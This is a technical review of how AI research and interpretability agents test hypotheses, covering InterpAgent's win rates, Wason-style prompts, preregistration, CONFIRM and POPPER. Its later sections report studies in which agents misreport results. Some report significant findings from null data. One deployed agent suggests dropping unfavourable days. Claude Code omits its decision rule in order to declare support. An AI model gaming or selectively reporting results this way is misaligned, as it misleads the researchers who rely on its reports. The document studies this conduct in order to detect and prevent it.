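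| Embedding similarity | How much closer the hypothesis is in meaning to activating texts than to others, according to a sentence-comparison model |
| p-value | How easily chance could produce the higher activations on the predicted positives |
| Cohen's d | The size of that difference in standard deviations |
| Judge score | A language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the hypothesis describes the strongest activating texts |

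InterpAgent ranks the candidates on each metric and orders them by their average rank. It uses the weakest scores to decide what to revise. A low detection score, for instance, suggests that the description is too broad. Only two of the seven metrics, the p-value and Cohen's d, use the strength of the feature's response. The other five compare the wording of the hypothesis with example texts.

When hypotheses with different meanings score about equally well, InterpAgent reports all of them and labels the feature polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. It applies this label only when at least two distinct hypotheses score above a threshold and neither matches or beats the other on every metric. This keeps the agent from choosing one hypothesis over the others without support from the tests.

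A tie can also mean that the tests failed to separate the hypotheses. For one feature, "coding snippets and equations" had an average rank of 2.29 and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" had 2.57, so InterpAgent reported several meanings. But on the feature's activations, the coding hypothesis separated positives from controls by 13.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.99 for the medical one (p = 0.064). The medical hypothesis ranked high mostly because of the metrics that compare wording. To find out whether the feature has both meanings, the agent could test code with no medical content and medical text with no code.

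### Do the win rates show an improvement?

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared InterpAgent's refined hypotheses with a one-shot baseline, a single description that the same backbone model wrote after reading texts that strongly activated the feature. InterpAgent then revised the description for up to four rounds. A refined hypothesis ranked first for 64% of 1,600 features with GPT-4o mini as the backbone, 79% of 300 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83% of 60 with Claude 4 Sonnet.

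These wins are less clear than they look because the refined hypotheses had up to four chances to rank first, compared with one for the baseline. The paper does not compare its percentages with chance. As a rough comparison that is not from the paper, suppose the five candidates in its appendix (the baseline and one hypothesis from each round) were equally good and their scores were independent. Each would rank first for 20% of features, so a refined hypothesis would rank first for 80% even if refinement had improved nothing.

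With Claude, the baseline won about 10 of 60 features, compared with 12 expected by chance (standard deviation about 3). With Gemini, it won 62 of 300, compared with 60 expected by chance. Both results are consistent with the five candidates being equally good.

GPT-4o mini did worse than that. The published 64% gives equal weight to two layers of the target model, although one supplied 1,500 of the 1,600 features. Pooling the features lowers the figure to 61%, so the baseline won about 39%, nearly twice what it would win by chance. On the same assumptions, the typical refined hypothesis was worse than the one it replaced.

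The assumption of independence is doubtful, however, since each round revises earlier work. If the four refined hypotheses were so alike that they always all beat the baseline or all lost to it, chance would give them 50% of the wins, and all three backbones would exceed that. The right benchmark is somewhere between 50% and 80%, but the published percentages aren't enough to determine where, so the win rates don't show whether the method is useful.

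The comparison also favours refinement in two ways. InterpAgent guided its revisions with the same metrics used to pick the winner. Refinement used far more computation, with 13 model calls and about 17,000 tokens per feature, compared with one call and about 730 tokens for the baseline. A fairer trial would let the backbone write five separate one-shot descriptions, pick the best with the same metrics, and compare it with InterpAgent's choice on new texts.

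Individual cases are more persuasive. For one feature, the baseline description was about knowledge and understanding of technology and troubleshooting, and missed that the feature responds to informal French. All four revisions mentioned French, and the top-ranked one separated its predicted positives from its controls by 2.53 standard deviations, while the baseline did not separate them at all. Some part of the loop found the response to French, but a second one-shot attempt might have found it too.

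### Rivals in name only

The French feature also illustrates how a list of hypotheses can fail to contain real alternatives. The four refined descriptions were:

- informal French syntax and colloquial expressions in tech troubleshooting contexts
- informal French phrasing in technology, troubleshooting and online communication
- French colloquial expressions and syntax in informal tech troubleshooting
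- informal French colloquial phrases in technology-related troubleshooting

These four descriptions are close to paraphrases, so few texts would activate the feature under one but not another. All four, like the baseline, mention technology. The final list omits a real rival, that the feature responds to informal French on any subject. A chatty French paragraph about cooking would test that hypothesis.

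InterpAgent is instructed to write revisions that differ in meaning and structure from earlier attempts, but this instruction was not enough to make its hypotheses diverse. The default workflow may be part of the reason. It generates one hypothesis, tests it, and revises it in response to criticism, while generating several hypotheses is optional. Each new candidate is therefore a revision of the previous one and keeps its assumptions.

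The paraphrases also give a rough idea of how noisy the ranking is. Their Cohen's d values ranged from −0.72 to 2.53, where a negative value means the feature responded more strongly to the controls than to the predicted positives. Descriptions that mean nearly the same thing should get similar scores, so the spread probably comes from the particular texts written to test each one. If so, a hypothesis can rank first because its test texts happened to suit it.

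A sensible alternative can also be a token rival if the agent lists it only to satisfy the prompt and never tests it. An instruction can set the number of hypotheses, as Haklay and colleagues do by requiring three to five per round, but the agent can still spend every experiment on its favourite. Ríos-García and colleagues counted many untested hypotheses, which suggests that this is common. Prompts such as Think-in-Opposites and Dual-Goal instead target the agent's choice of tests.

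Samiei and colleagues have evidence from people that thinking up hypotheses and tests is not enough. In one condition, participants proposed their own tests of the machine but saw the results of tests that someone else had chosen. Under the AND rule, 12% of them identified the right objects, compared with 69% of those who saw the results of their own tests and 45% of those who only watched another person. The mismatched results may have confused them, which would explain why they did worse than those who only watched. Still, considering alternatives didn't help them when they couldn't see the results of their own tests. An agent that lists five hypotheses and then receives a fixed set of standard measurements could have a similar problem.

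A scaffold can detect many hypotheses that are rivals in name only by comparing their predictions. It gives each hypothesis to a separate model instance that can't see the others, and asks what the hypothesis predicts for, say, 20 candidate inputs. If two hypotheses lead to the same predictions on all 20, the scaffold asks the agent for an input on which they would differ, and merges them if the agent can't supply one. It should not merge them just because they agree on the 20 inputs. Even if those inputs were a random sample, the hypotheses could still disagree on up to 14% of all inputs, at 95% confidence.

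The scaffold can also use these predictions to block any experiment for which all remaining hypotheses predict the same result, since its expected information gain is zero. It can check whether the agent tested each hypothesis it discarded by counting the completed experiments in which that hypothesis and the favourite predicted different results. If the count is zero, the scaffold can reopen the hypothesis or require the final report to list it as untested.

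This check requires knowing which hypothesis the agent favoured when it chose each test. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) makes the favoured hypothesis easy to see by using a version of the Blicket game in which the model must alternate between stating a guess and running a test for 45 turns. InterpAgent's logs already contain its hypotheses, test texts and activations, so researchers could count the rival hypotheses it neglected in past runs without new experiments on the target model.

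## Prompting for tests that could refute the hypothesis

A simple remedy for confirmation-seeking is a prompt instruction that steers the agent towards tests its current hypothesis might fail. Psychologists developed such instructions for people, using a number puzzle from 1960. *Failing to Falsify* applies two of them to language models.

### Wason's 2-4-6 task

The psychologist Peter Wason told participants that the triple 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover the rule. They proposed other triples, and the experimenter said whether each one fitted. They could guess the rule at any time and continue after a wrong guess.

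A common first guess is "numbers increasing by 2". The participant proposes 6, 8, 10 and then 20, 22, 24, and hears yes both times. But Wason's rule was any three increasing numbers, so every triple that increases by 2 gets a yes and cannot show that the guess is wrong. The triple 2, 4, 7 can, because the guess predicts a no and the answer is yes.

A test is compatible if the triple fits the current guess and incompatible if it does not. Of Wason's 29 participants, 6 announced the correct rule on their first attempt and 21 eventually did. Those 6 had averaged 1.79 incompatible tests for every compatible one, compared with 0.24 for participants whose first announcement was wrong.

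### The I:C ratio

*Failing to Falsify* uses the same ratio, called I:C, for language models:

I:C = Σ Iₑ / Σ Cₑ

where Iₑ and Cₑ are the numbers of incompatible and compatible tests in game e, and the sums run over all games. Counting stops at the first correct guess. If the model never finds the rule, every test counts.

Suppose the hidden rule is "all three numbers are even" and the first example is 12, −36, −36. The model guesses that the second and third numbers must be equal. It tests 2, 4, 4 and 4, 6, 6, which are compatible with its guess, and then 2, 4, 6, which is incompatible. All three get a yes, so the third test refutes the guess, and the model switches to the correct rule. This game has one incompatible test (I = 1) and two compatible tests (C = 2), a ratio of 0.5. In a second game, the model never finds the rule, and 5 of its 45 tests are incompatible. Pooling the tests from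 both games gives I:C = (1 + 5) / (2 + 40) ≈ 0.14.

The pooled figure is close to the failed game's because that game contributed 45 of the 48 tests. The published ratios are weighted towards failed games in the same way. For one model, QwQ-32B, a prompt discouraging confirmation-seeking barely changed the pooled ratio (0.36 to 0.37), even though the ratio in solved games rose from 0.66 to 0.91.

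### The games and the two prompts

The test set has 16 hidden rules in four groups of four, and each starting triple fits all four rules in its group. For example, 97, 67, 37 fits "all prime", "contains a prime", "all positive" and "non-increasing". Each group has five starting triples, and each triple is played once with each of the group's four rules, which makes 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 games. A game lasts 45 rounds. In each round the model states its guess, proposes a triple and is told whether the triple fits the rule. It is never told whether its guess is right. A game counts as solved if any guess matched the rule, even if the model later changed its guess.

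The researchers ran eight models in eleven configurations, because three Qwen3 models played both with and without thinking (written reasoning before each answer). The baseline prompt follows Wason's instructions.

**Think-in-Opposites** adds a procedure to the baseline. Before each test, the model picks one feature of the example triple, imagines a triple that is opposite in that respect, and tests it. If the new triple still fits the hidden rule, the feature is probably irrelevant. If it doesn't, the feature might be crucial. The prompt summarizes this as "test triples that both confirm and contradict your current idea".

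The procedure comes from a training session for people. *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process* (Branchini, Burro and Bianchi, 2023) found that trained participants discovered Wason's rule more often and faster than a control group. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) reports a later experiment that included a group that analysed the features of the first triple without looking for opposites. Thinking in opposites nearly doubled the success rate, and testing more triples did not explain the improvement.

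**Dual-Goal** changes the task instead of advising the model to seek refutation. Triples that fit the hidden rule are labeled DAX, and all others are labeled MED. In every round the model must state one rule for DAX and another for MED, and the answer to each test is "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no. The MED rule is meant to cover every triple that the DAX rule doesn't, so a test that fits the MED guess is incompatible with the DAX guess. A model that only tries to confirm its guesses will therefore still run incompatible tests, as long as it tries to confirm both. According to Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, people did this in an earlier study of the labels.

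### Effects on rule discovery

Each cell gives the share of the 80 games solved, with I:C in brackets.

| Backbone | Baseline | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With thinking** | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% (0.15) | 36% (0.35) | 40% (0.55) |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% (0.19) | 48% (0.26) | 58% (0.40) |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% (0.14) | 61% (0.54) | 60% (0.77) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35% (0.32) | 46% (0.48) | 50% (0.61) |
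| QwQ-32B | 50% (0.36) | 59% (0.37) | 58% (0.81) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% (0.66) | 78% (0.75) | 78% (0.77) |
| **Without thinking** | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% (0.35) | 6% (0.30) | 8% (0.57) |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% (0.72) | 29% (0.90) | 13% (0.41) |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% (0.50) | 36% (0.63) | 10% (0.46) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21% (0.37) | 38% (0.50) | 20% (0.53) |
| GPT-4o | 11% (0.25) | 16% (0.17) | 14% (0.34) |

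At baseline, every ratio is below 1, so all the models ran mostly compatible tests. The paper's headline result is an average rise in rule discovery from 42% to 56% with the prompts. Those figures match the six thinking configurations, averaged over both prompts. Across all eleven configurations, the rise is from 32% to 39%.

With thinking, Dual-Goal added about 15 points and Think-in-Opposites about 12. Without thinking, Think-in-Opposites added about 6 points, Dual-Goal subtracted about 6, and neither changed I:C significantly.

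The success rate of Qwen3-32B without thinking fell from 33% to 10% under Dual-Goal, and poor tests explain only part of the fall. In the baseline, the model solved 26 games, 18 with its first guess, before running any test. Under Dual-Goal it solved 8, all with its first guess. More than half of the loss therefore occurred before the first test, perhaps because stating two rules at once was too demanding without room to reason. The rest came from the testing stage, where the model had solved 8 games in the baseline. In 45 rounds of testing under Dual-Goal, it found no correct rule that it had not already guessed.

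Much of Dual-Goal's benefit came from the three rules about signs (all negative, all positive, mixed), where average success among the thinking configurations rose from 14% to 72%. Think-in-Opposites raised it only to 26%. On rules about primes, cubes, multiples and last digits, Dual-Goal lowered success from 65% to 57%, while Think-in-Opposites raised it to 71%. The significance tests treat each game as a separate unit, but the 80 games share 16 rules, so the very small p-values overstate the evidence that the result extends to new rules.

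Extra computation does not explain all of the gain. Dual-Goal nearly doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's turns with thinking, from 1,088 to 2,142 tokens. But Qwen3-14B improved from 34% to 58% with almost no change in length, and QwQ-32B improved under Think-in-Opposites while writing less.

A further experiment suggests that this remedy overlaps with listing rival hypotheses. The researchers gave three thinking models 12 candidate rules, described as equally likely, and allowed only four tests. Think-in-Opposites raised I:C from 1.00 to 2.05 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.87 to 1.91 for Qwen3-14B, but average success across the three models rose only from 75% to 79%. The researchers think the easier task left little room for improvement. A model may also need the instruction less when the rival rules are already in its prompt.

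The strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained only about 5 points from either prompt, and newer models may already look for refutations without being told. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) gave 12 models a version of Wason's task that uses words. For example, the hidden category might be "animal" and the first example three vertebrates. GPT-5.2-Chat did best, solving 75% of the games, and only 27% of its tests were compatible with its current guess. In 92% of the games it failed, it proposed at some point a rule about the words themselves, such as their first letter. An instruction about tests might not prevent that mistake.

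### Blickets, fine-tuning and mathematics

*Failing to Falsify* also uses 192 Blicket games, some with a third rule besides AND and OR, under which exactly one blicket must be on the machine. Think-in-Opposites raised success by about 9 percentage points on average when models used thinking and by 0.3 points when they didn't. Qwen3-32B with thinking gained the most, from 57% to 86%, while QwQ-32B and the DeepSeek model gained 2 points each. The researchers left Dual-Goal out of these games because a hypothesis about blickets has no well-defined opposite.

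The researchers then tried to train models to keep this habit without the instruction. They collected the test turns that a model produced under Think-in-Opposites in the number game, removed the instruction from the prompts, and trained models to reproduce those turns. After training on its own turns, Qwen3-32B solved 64% of the number games without the instruction, up from 41%. Qwen3-8B solved 44% after training on the larger model's ordinary turns and 59% after training on its Think-in-Opposites turns. The Qwen3-8B comparison is more informative because it separates the effect of the instruction from the effect of copying a stronger player.

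Part of the effect carried over to new tasks. The trained Qwen3-32B solved 77% of the Blicket games, up from 57%, although the prompt alone had reached 86%. None of the trained 8B models improved significantly on that game. On math problems, the researchers told models when an answer was wrong and allowed up to five retries. Training on its own Think-in-Opposites turns raised Qwen3-8B's final score from 33% to 60% on the AIME 2025 competition problems and from 30% to 40% on a harder set. The 32B model's gains were small and not significant. The study didn't train either model on its own ordinary turns for comparison, so practice at the number game may account for some of the improvement.

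### When a compatible test can refute

Klayman and Ha object to treating compatible tests as a sign of bias. They argue that the kind of test that can refute a guess depends on how the guess relates to the true rule, which the investigator doesn't know in advance. Their example is the guess "increasing by 2".

| True rule | The guess is | Tests that can refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Too narrow | Incompatible only, such as 2, 4, 7 (answer: yes) |
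| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | Compatible only, such as 1, 3, 5 (answer: no) |
| Three even numbers | Partly right | Either, such as 1, 3, 5 (no) or 4, 6, 2 (yes) |

The same cases arise with the attention head from the earlier examples. For each sentence, the agent checks whether the last word puts its largest weight on the token just before it. Suppose the agent guesses that this happens only when that token is a name, but it actually happens with any token. "In the garden, Peter slept" is compatible with the guess and can't refute it, because the largest weight falls on "Peter", as the guess predicts. "At the station, Maria patiently waited" is incompatible with the guess and refutes it, because the largest weight falls on "patiently", which isn't a name.

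Suppose the agent guesses that the head does this in every sentence, but it actually does so only in short ones. A long sentence ending in "Maria waited" is compatible with the guess, and it refutes the guess when the largest weight falls on the first word instead. Because the guess covers every sentence, no incompatible test exists, so an agent that ran this good test would have an I:C of zero.

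Klayman and Ha also show that compatible tests are often the more productive kind when the property is rare. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 tokens in a million, and the agent's hypothesis also picks out 10,000, of which 6,000 are correct. The hypothesis wrongly includes 4,000 tokens and wrongly leaves out another 4,000. A random compatible test refutes it with probability 4,000/10,000, or 40%. A random incompatible test does so with probability 4,000/990,000, or about 0.4%. In general, if the property and the hypothesis each cover a share p of cases, then

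(chance that a compatible test refutes) / (chance that an incompatible test refutes) = (1 − p) / p

which is 99 when p = 0.01. The calculation assumes random tests within each group. An agent can do much better by choosing incompatible inputs that differ from a known positive in only one respect, as Think-in-Opposites recommends.

*Failing to Falsify* acknowledges the objection and replies that its hidden rules are generally broad, as Wason's was. This is only partly convincing, because although "at least one odd number" is broad, "all three are cubes" fits fewer than one in 10,000 possible triples. If the hidden rule is "all prime" and the guess is "contains a prime", no incompatible test can refute the guess, but the compatible triple 7, 4, 4 does. The higher success rates are still good evidence that the prompts help thinking models on this set of rules, but a rise in I:C is not an improvement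 in itself.

A better process measure is the share of tests that contradict the current guess. Bertolazzi and colleagues report shares from 18% for Llama-4-Maverick to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B. The share fell as the proportion of compatible tests rose (rank correlation −0.94), but they had designed their games so that early guesses would be too narrow. A scaffold could compute this share from an interpretability agent's logged predictions and results, without knowing the correct explanation. However, a low share would be ambiguous, because a correct hypothesis would also produce one.

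### Transfer to interpretability

*Failing to Falsify* reports no trial of either prompt on an interpretability agent. Haklay and colleagues gave their agent a similar instruction but did not measure its effect separately. The gains on number triples are therefore a reason to run such a trial, but they don't predict its result.

Interpretability experiments give less clear-cut results than the number game, where every answer is a correct yes or no. An attention head might put a weight of 0.45 on "patiently" and 0.40 on "Maria", and an agent that favors the name hypothesis can call this a near miss. Recording the prediction and the pass criterion before the test makes that harder. Even a clear contrary result may only mean that the component behaves inconsistently.

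Klayman and Ha extend their analysis to such cases. If z is the chance that a test contradicts the hypothesis, and e is the chance that it would contradict even the best possible description, then

expected change in belief = 2 × (z − e) × (current probability that the hypothesis is the best one).

Suppose the best description of an attention head still fails on 10% of sentences, and the agent gives its own hypothesis a 50% chance of being that description. A test with a 15% overall chance of contradicting the hypothesis shifts the agent's belief by 5 percentage points on average, while one with a 40% chance shifts it by 30. The agent should therefore look for inputs on which its hypothesis is much more likely to fail than the best description would be, whether or not those inputs fit the pattern the hypothesis describes.

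Running an experiment on a model also takes more resources than testing a number triple. The game allows 45 tests, while Haklay and colleagues' agent averaged 14.2 tool calls per component. That number of calls may be enough, since the thinking models that solved a game under either prompt needed between 6 and 11 tests on average. Testing a sentence that might refute the hypothesis also takes no more resources than testing one that probably won't, so a small budget is a reason to choose tests carefully but doesn't justify avoiding refutation.

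Dual-Goal will often be hard to apply because many hypotheses about components have no useful opposite. An agent could state one rule for when a feature is active on a token and another for when it is inactive. But the opposite of "this head attends to the previous token" is "it attends somewhere else", which suggests no particular test. "This MLP counts the x tokens" has the same problem.

Think-in-Opposites is easier to adapt because it reverses a feature of the input and does not need an opposite hypothesis. An agent applying it to its ten short sentences would be prompted to try moving the name away from the last word and making the sentence longer. These tests distinguished the three accounts of the head earlier, and the agent now reaches them without first listing the accounts.

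Unlike Wason's participants, the agent can also start from the result. It can run the target model on a large sample of ordinary text, collect the tokens on which a feature is active, and check which of them its hypothesis fails to cover. Klayman and Ha show that this finds the same errors as incompatible tests, usually faster when the property is rare. In the example with a million tokens, 40% of the active tokens contradict the hypothesis, compared with 0.4% of the incompatible tokens.

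Both methods change only the text the agent examines, so the agent still needs an intervention to learn whether the model's predictions depend on the head.

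## Fixing predictions and pass criteria before the experiment

An agent that chooses a good test can still interpret the result in favour of its hypothesis. For example, it might dismiss a narrow lead for "patiently" over "Maria" as a near miss for the name hypothesis. Preregistration prevents this because the scaffold holds the agent to the prediction and pass criterion it recorded before the test.

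The practice of fixing predictions and pass criteria in advance comes from research on people. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes two habits that this practice restrains. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. HARKing means presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it came first. For an agent, another attempt at either takes seconds and costs almost nothing.

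### A record for the example head

Suppose the agent has finished exploring the head and favours the previous-token account. It also thinks the model uses the head's output to continue repeated text, as in an induction circuit. Its record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The head attends to the token just before the current one, in sentences of any length, and the model uses its output to continue repeated text |
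| Component | The head's layer and number, and the exact version of the target model |
| Search so far | 1 head, 4 hypotheses, 31 sentences. None of these sentences may appear in the tests |
| Test 1: prompts | 200 unseen sentences. Half are longer than 20 tokens, and in half of each length group the last name is not next to the last word |
| Test 1: metric | Number of sentences in which the last word puts its largest weight on the previous token, however small the lead |
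| Test 1: criterion | Pass at 172 or more, refuted at 148 or fewer, otherwise unresolved |
| Test 2: prompts | 200 unseen sequences of random words that start to repeat, such as A B C A B |
| Test 2: intervention | Replace the head's output with its average output on ordinary text |
| Test 2: metric | Average fall in the probability of the correct next word |
| Test 2: criterion | Pass if the 95% confidence interval is entirely above 0.05, refuted if entirely below, otherwise unresolved |
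| Exclusions | Before running the model, drop any sequence containing a word that splits into several tokens |
| Verdict | Supported if both tests pass, refuted if either refutes, otherwise unresolved |

The counts in test 1 come from a judgement that "previous-token head" is a misleading name if the description holds in less than 80% of sentences. With 172 successes in 200, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the true share is just above 80%, and with 148 the upper end is just below it. Both rival accounts predict about 100 successes, so the head would clearly fail the test if either were true. The head in Pythia-160M whose strongest attention was to the previous token in only 42% of cases would fail too. The near miss with "patiently" counts as a success for the previous-token account.

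Test 2 sets a minimum effect of 0.05 because, with enough prompts, almost any component has an effect that differs detectably from zero. The two tests need no correction for multiple testing, since the hypothesis must pass both. If passing either one were enough, the agent would have two chances to pass by luck.

### Locking the record and logging changes

Writing down predictions and pass criteria doesn't fix them if the agent can edit the record later. *CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement for agents that analyse brain scans. The language model fills in a machine-readable plan, and the scaffold checks that it has every required field. Before any code reads the outcome data, the scaffold computes a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. Fixed scripts then run the analysis and apply the criteria. The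 model receives the output only to write a summary, and the scaffold discards any number in the summary that doesn't match the output.

A hash shows that the plan did not change, but not that the agent wrote it before seeing the result. In a clinical trial, researchers register the plan before the data exist, but an agent can query the target model at any time, so it could run the 200 sentences first and then record what it found as a prediction. The scaffold therefore has to withhold the test prompts from the agent until the record is locked, and log every call to the target model.

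A crash can also force researchers to depart from their plan. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the researchers logged every departure in an append-only file and could repeat a failed run only after logging a deviation. Before the fifth and last attempt at one run, they wrote down that another failure would count as missing data, and they recorded it that way when it failed. The log in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) has a column listing the results that nobody had yet seen when each change was made. This is useful because a change does little harm unless the researchers have already seen the result, in which case the test becomes exploratory.

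CONFIRM applies a similar rule to failed hypotheses. The agent may propose a revised plan, but the original keeps its failing verdict and the revision needs its own test.

Complete logs also help an outside reader detect selective reporting. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested an automated checker on the output of AI scientist systems, some of which had tried several methods and reported only the best. The checker caught 32% of these cases from the AI-written paper alone and 67% when it also had the logs and code, with a similar rate of false alarms.

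### Twenty inert components

Suppose an agent ablates 20 components that contribute nothing to a behaviour and tests each at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

On average, one inert component passes. If the agent writes up only that component, the reader sees one significant result and can't tell that the agent tested 19 others.

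One solution is to correct for the number of tests. With 20 tests, the simplest correction (Bonferroni) lowers the threshold to 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which brings the chance of any false finding back to about 5%. Holm's procedure starts from the same threshold. The correction makes real effects harder to find. An effect with an 80% chance of passing at the 5% level has only about a 41% chance at the stricter threshold.

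The correction also requires an accurate count of the tests. CONFIRM uses the largest of three numbers: the tests the agent declared, the tests in its interaction history, and the measurements the code analysed. An agent's own count isn't reliable, even when it tries to be careful. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) found that agents often corrected their own results for multiple tests, but this did not make the results valid because the agents had chosen which tests to count after seeing the data.

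The other solution is to explore on one set of prompts and confirm on another. If the agent takes only its best candidate to fresh prompts, it runs only one test on them, so the 5% threshold is valid no matter how many ideas it tried before. In the example, the chance of a false finding that survives both stages is about 0.64 × 0.05, or 3%.

*Explore or Confirm?* (2026) illustrates why fresh data are useful even after correcting for multiple comparisons. It tested whether clearer instructions help agents choose among candidates, using six comparisons fixed in advance. Only one remained significant after Holm's correction, in which an explicit selection rule raised DeepSeek V3.1's score by 0.07. On 120 new random seeds, the gain was 0.008, with an interval from −0.036 to 0.052.

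The scaffold should draw the confirmation prompts from the full range of text the hypothesis covers, because new prompts built on the old template would still not distinguish between the rival explanations of the head.

### POPPER

Fixing the whole plan in advance is awkward when the agent can't foresee which tests it will need. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin et al., 2025) presents POPPER, a system that starts from a broad hypothesis, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", and fixes one small test per round.

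1. A design agent derives a consequence that the available data could check, and states a null hypothesis (no relationship) and an alternative. It sees the names and columns of the data tables, but not their contents.
2. The design agent criticises and revises its proposal. A relevance checker, also a language model, then rejects the test if its null hypothesis doesn't follow from the main one, "ZAP70 does not regulate interleukin-2".
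3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis code and returns a p-value.
4. The scaffold converts the p-value into an e-value, multiplies it into a running total, and declares the hypothesis validated if the total reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted rate of false positives.

The conversion is

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, this becomes e = 0.5/√p, so small p-values give large e-values. If the null hypothesis is true, every p-value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and e averages exactly 1. A running product of such values averages at most 1 as well, so its chance of ever reaching 10 is at most one in ten. With α = 0.1, the false-positive rate therefore stays within 10% whenever the agent decides to stop.

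For ZAP70, the first test gave p = 1.0, so e = 0.5. The second gave p = 0.0088, so e ≈ 5.33 and the total rose to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, and the published totals imply that it counted as another 0.5. The fourth gave p = 0.00047, which took the total to 30.8, past the 10 required. This flexibility makes the method stricter on a single test, which would need p = 0.0025 to reach 10 by itself.

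Huang and colleagues tested POPPER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its language model. They measured false positives on data whose columns they shuffled to destroy any real relationship, and statistical power on hypotheses they took to be true. Of the three benchmarks, DiscoveryBench covers several fields, and the other two concern genes that regulate an immune protein.

| Method | False positives: DiscoveryBench / interleukin-2 / interferon-gamma | Power: same order |
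|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10% / 8% / 9% | 64% / 58% / 59% |
| POPPER without relevance checker | 13% / 34% / 30% | 61% / 90% / 72% |
| POPPER with Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31% / 26% / 17% | 74% / 80% / 65% |
| ReAct, a general-purpose coding agent | 8% / 0% / 0% | 38% / 1% / 2% |

Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values, assumes independent tests and doesn't account for an agent that stops testing when the results look good. Without the relevance checker, refuting an irrelevant null hypothesis would count as support for the main hypothesis.

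On the interleukin-2 task, nine human specialists had error rates and power similar to POPPER's, and POPPER was 9.7 times faster. The sample was too small to establish that POPPER and the specialists perform equally well.

The mathematical guarantee depends on valid p-values, which a language model has to produce. Misread p-values accounted for 36% of the failures Huang and colleagues analysed. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, false positives reached 78% on the interleukin-2 benchmark. The guarantee also assumes that the agent chooses each test before seeing the data, but the execution agent inspects the data first.

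Like ordinary significance tests, POPPER is designed to refute the claim that no relationship exists, not the agent's own hypothesis, despite its name. If the accumulated evidence never reaches the threshold, the hypothesis is unvalidated but not refuted. An interpretability agent that used this method would still need a criterion for rejecting its explanation.

### Selective reporting by agents

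In studies of data analysis, agents have selected favourable results. Gunsilius and colleagues gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result in 54% to 98% of cases, whereas a valid test would do so in 5%. The request encouraged the agents to search for a finding, so these rates may not apply to neutral instructions. But agents in ordinary use face similar pressure. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes a deployed agent that sometimes recommended dropping the days with unfavourable readings.

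A more capable model may not solve this. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) tested fourteen models on simulated data about hospital mergers. The models that were most accurate under neutral instructions were often the ones whose conclusions shifted most when the prompt hinted at a desired answer.

Gunsilius and colleagues also propose a way to detect selection. Because an agent is a program, a researcher can reset it and rerun it on random subsets of the data. If the agent picks the same analysis more often on subsets where that analysis looks favourable, the results are influencing its choice. GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search on one real dataset, but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. The same check could work on subsets of prompts in an interpretability investigation, though it requires many runs.

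An agent may not follow a plan just because it wrote one. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Code and Codex each test 20 times whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Claude Code ran 2.6 times as many statistical models as its written plans implied. Codex matched its plans on average, but individual runs varied widely.

The pass criterion was the most vulnerable part. When the prompt asked for findings that supported the hypothesis, the share of Claude Code's runs that declared support rose from 10% to 90%, while its estimates hardly changed. The agent did this mainly by leaving out its decision rule, not by loosening it. A scaffold that requires the rule in advance and applies it in code would prevent this omission.

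*Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) comes closest to measuring the effect of a fixed criterion. Three agents studied simulated monthly investment returns and said whether they had found a forecasting model that would beat the historical average. In one condition, an extra sentence told them to say yes only if they would reject "no predictability" at the 5% level after accounting for everything they had tried.

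| Backbone | False positives without / with the rule | Real signals detected without / with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% / 3% | 74% / 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% / 0% | 59% / 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% / 1% | 71% / 15% |

The rule nearly eliminated false positives, but its effect on how many real signals the agents detected varied widely. A conventional test as strict as Opus had become would detect about 39% of the signals, so Opus lost no more detections than is normal at that strictness. A conventional test with a 1% false-positive rate would detect about 25%, far more than Sol and somewhat more than Terra, so the rule made those two agents overcautious. The experimenter wrote the rule and the agents still chose their analyses freely, so the study tests the effect of stating a criterion, not of locking in an analysis plan.

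CONFIRM locks the plan in advance, but its main comparison doesn't measure the effect of doing so. Wei and colleagues built 150 flawed brain-imaging claims that a sound system should withhold. The strictest version of CONFIRM accepted none of them and a looser version accepted at most 3%, while other decision methods accepted 23% to 38%. Every method judged the same frozen analyses, so the difference came from CONFIRM's fixed checks, especially the one for differences between scanning sites. The strictest version also withheld 59% of the claims that published research supports, although most of these did not replicate in the study's own data.

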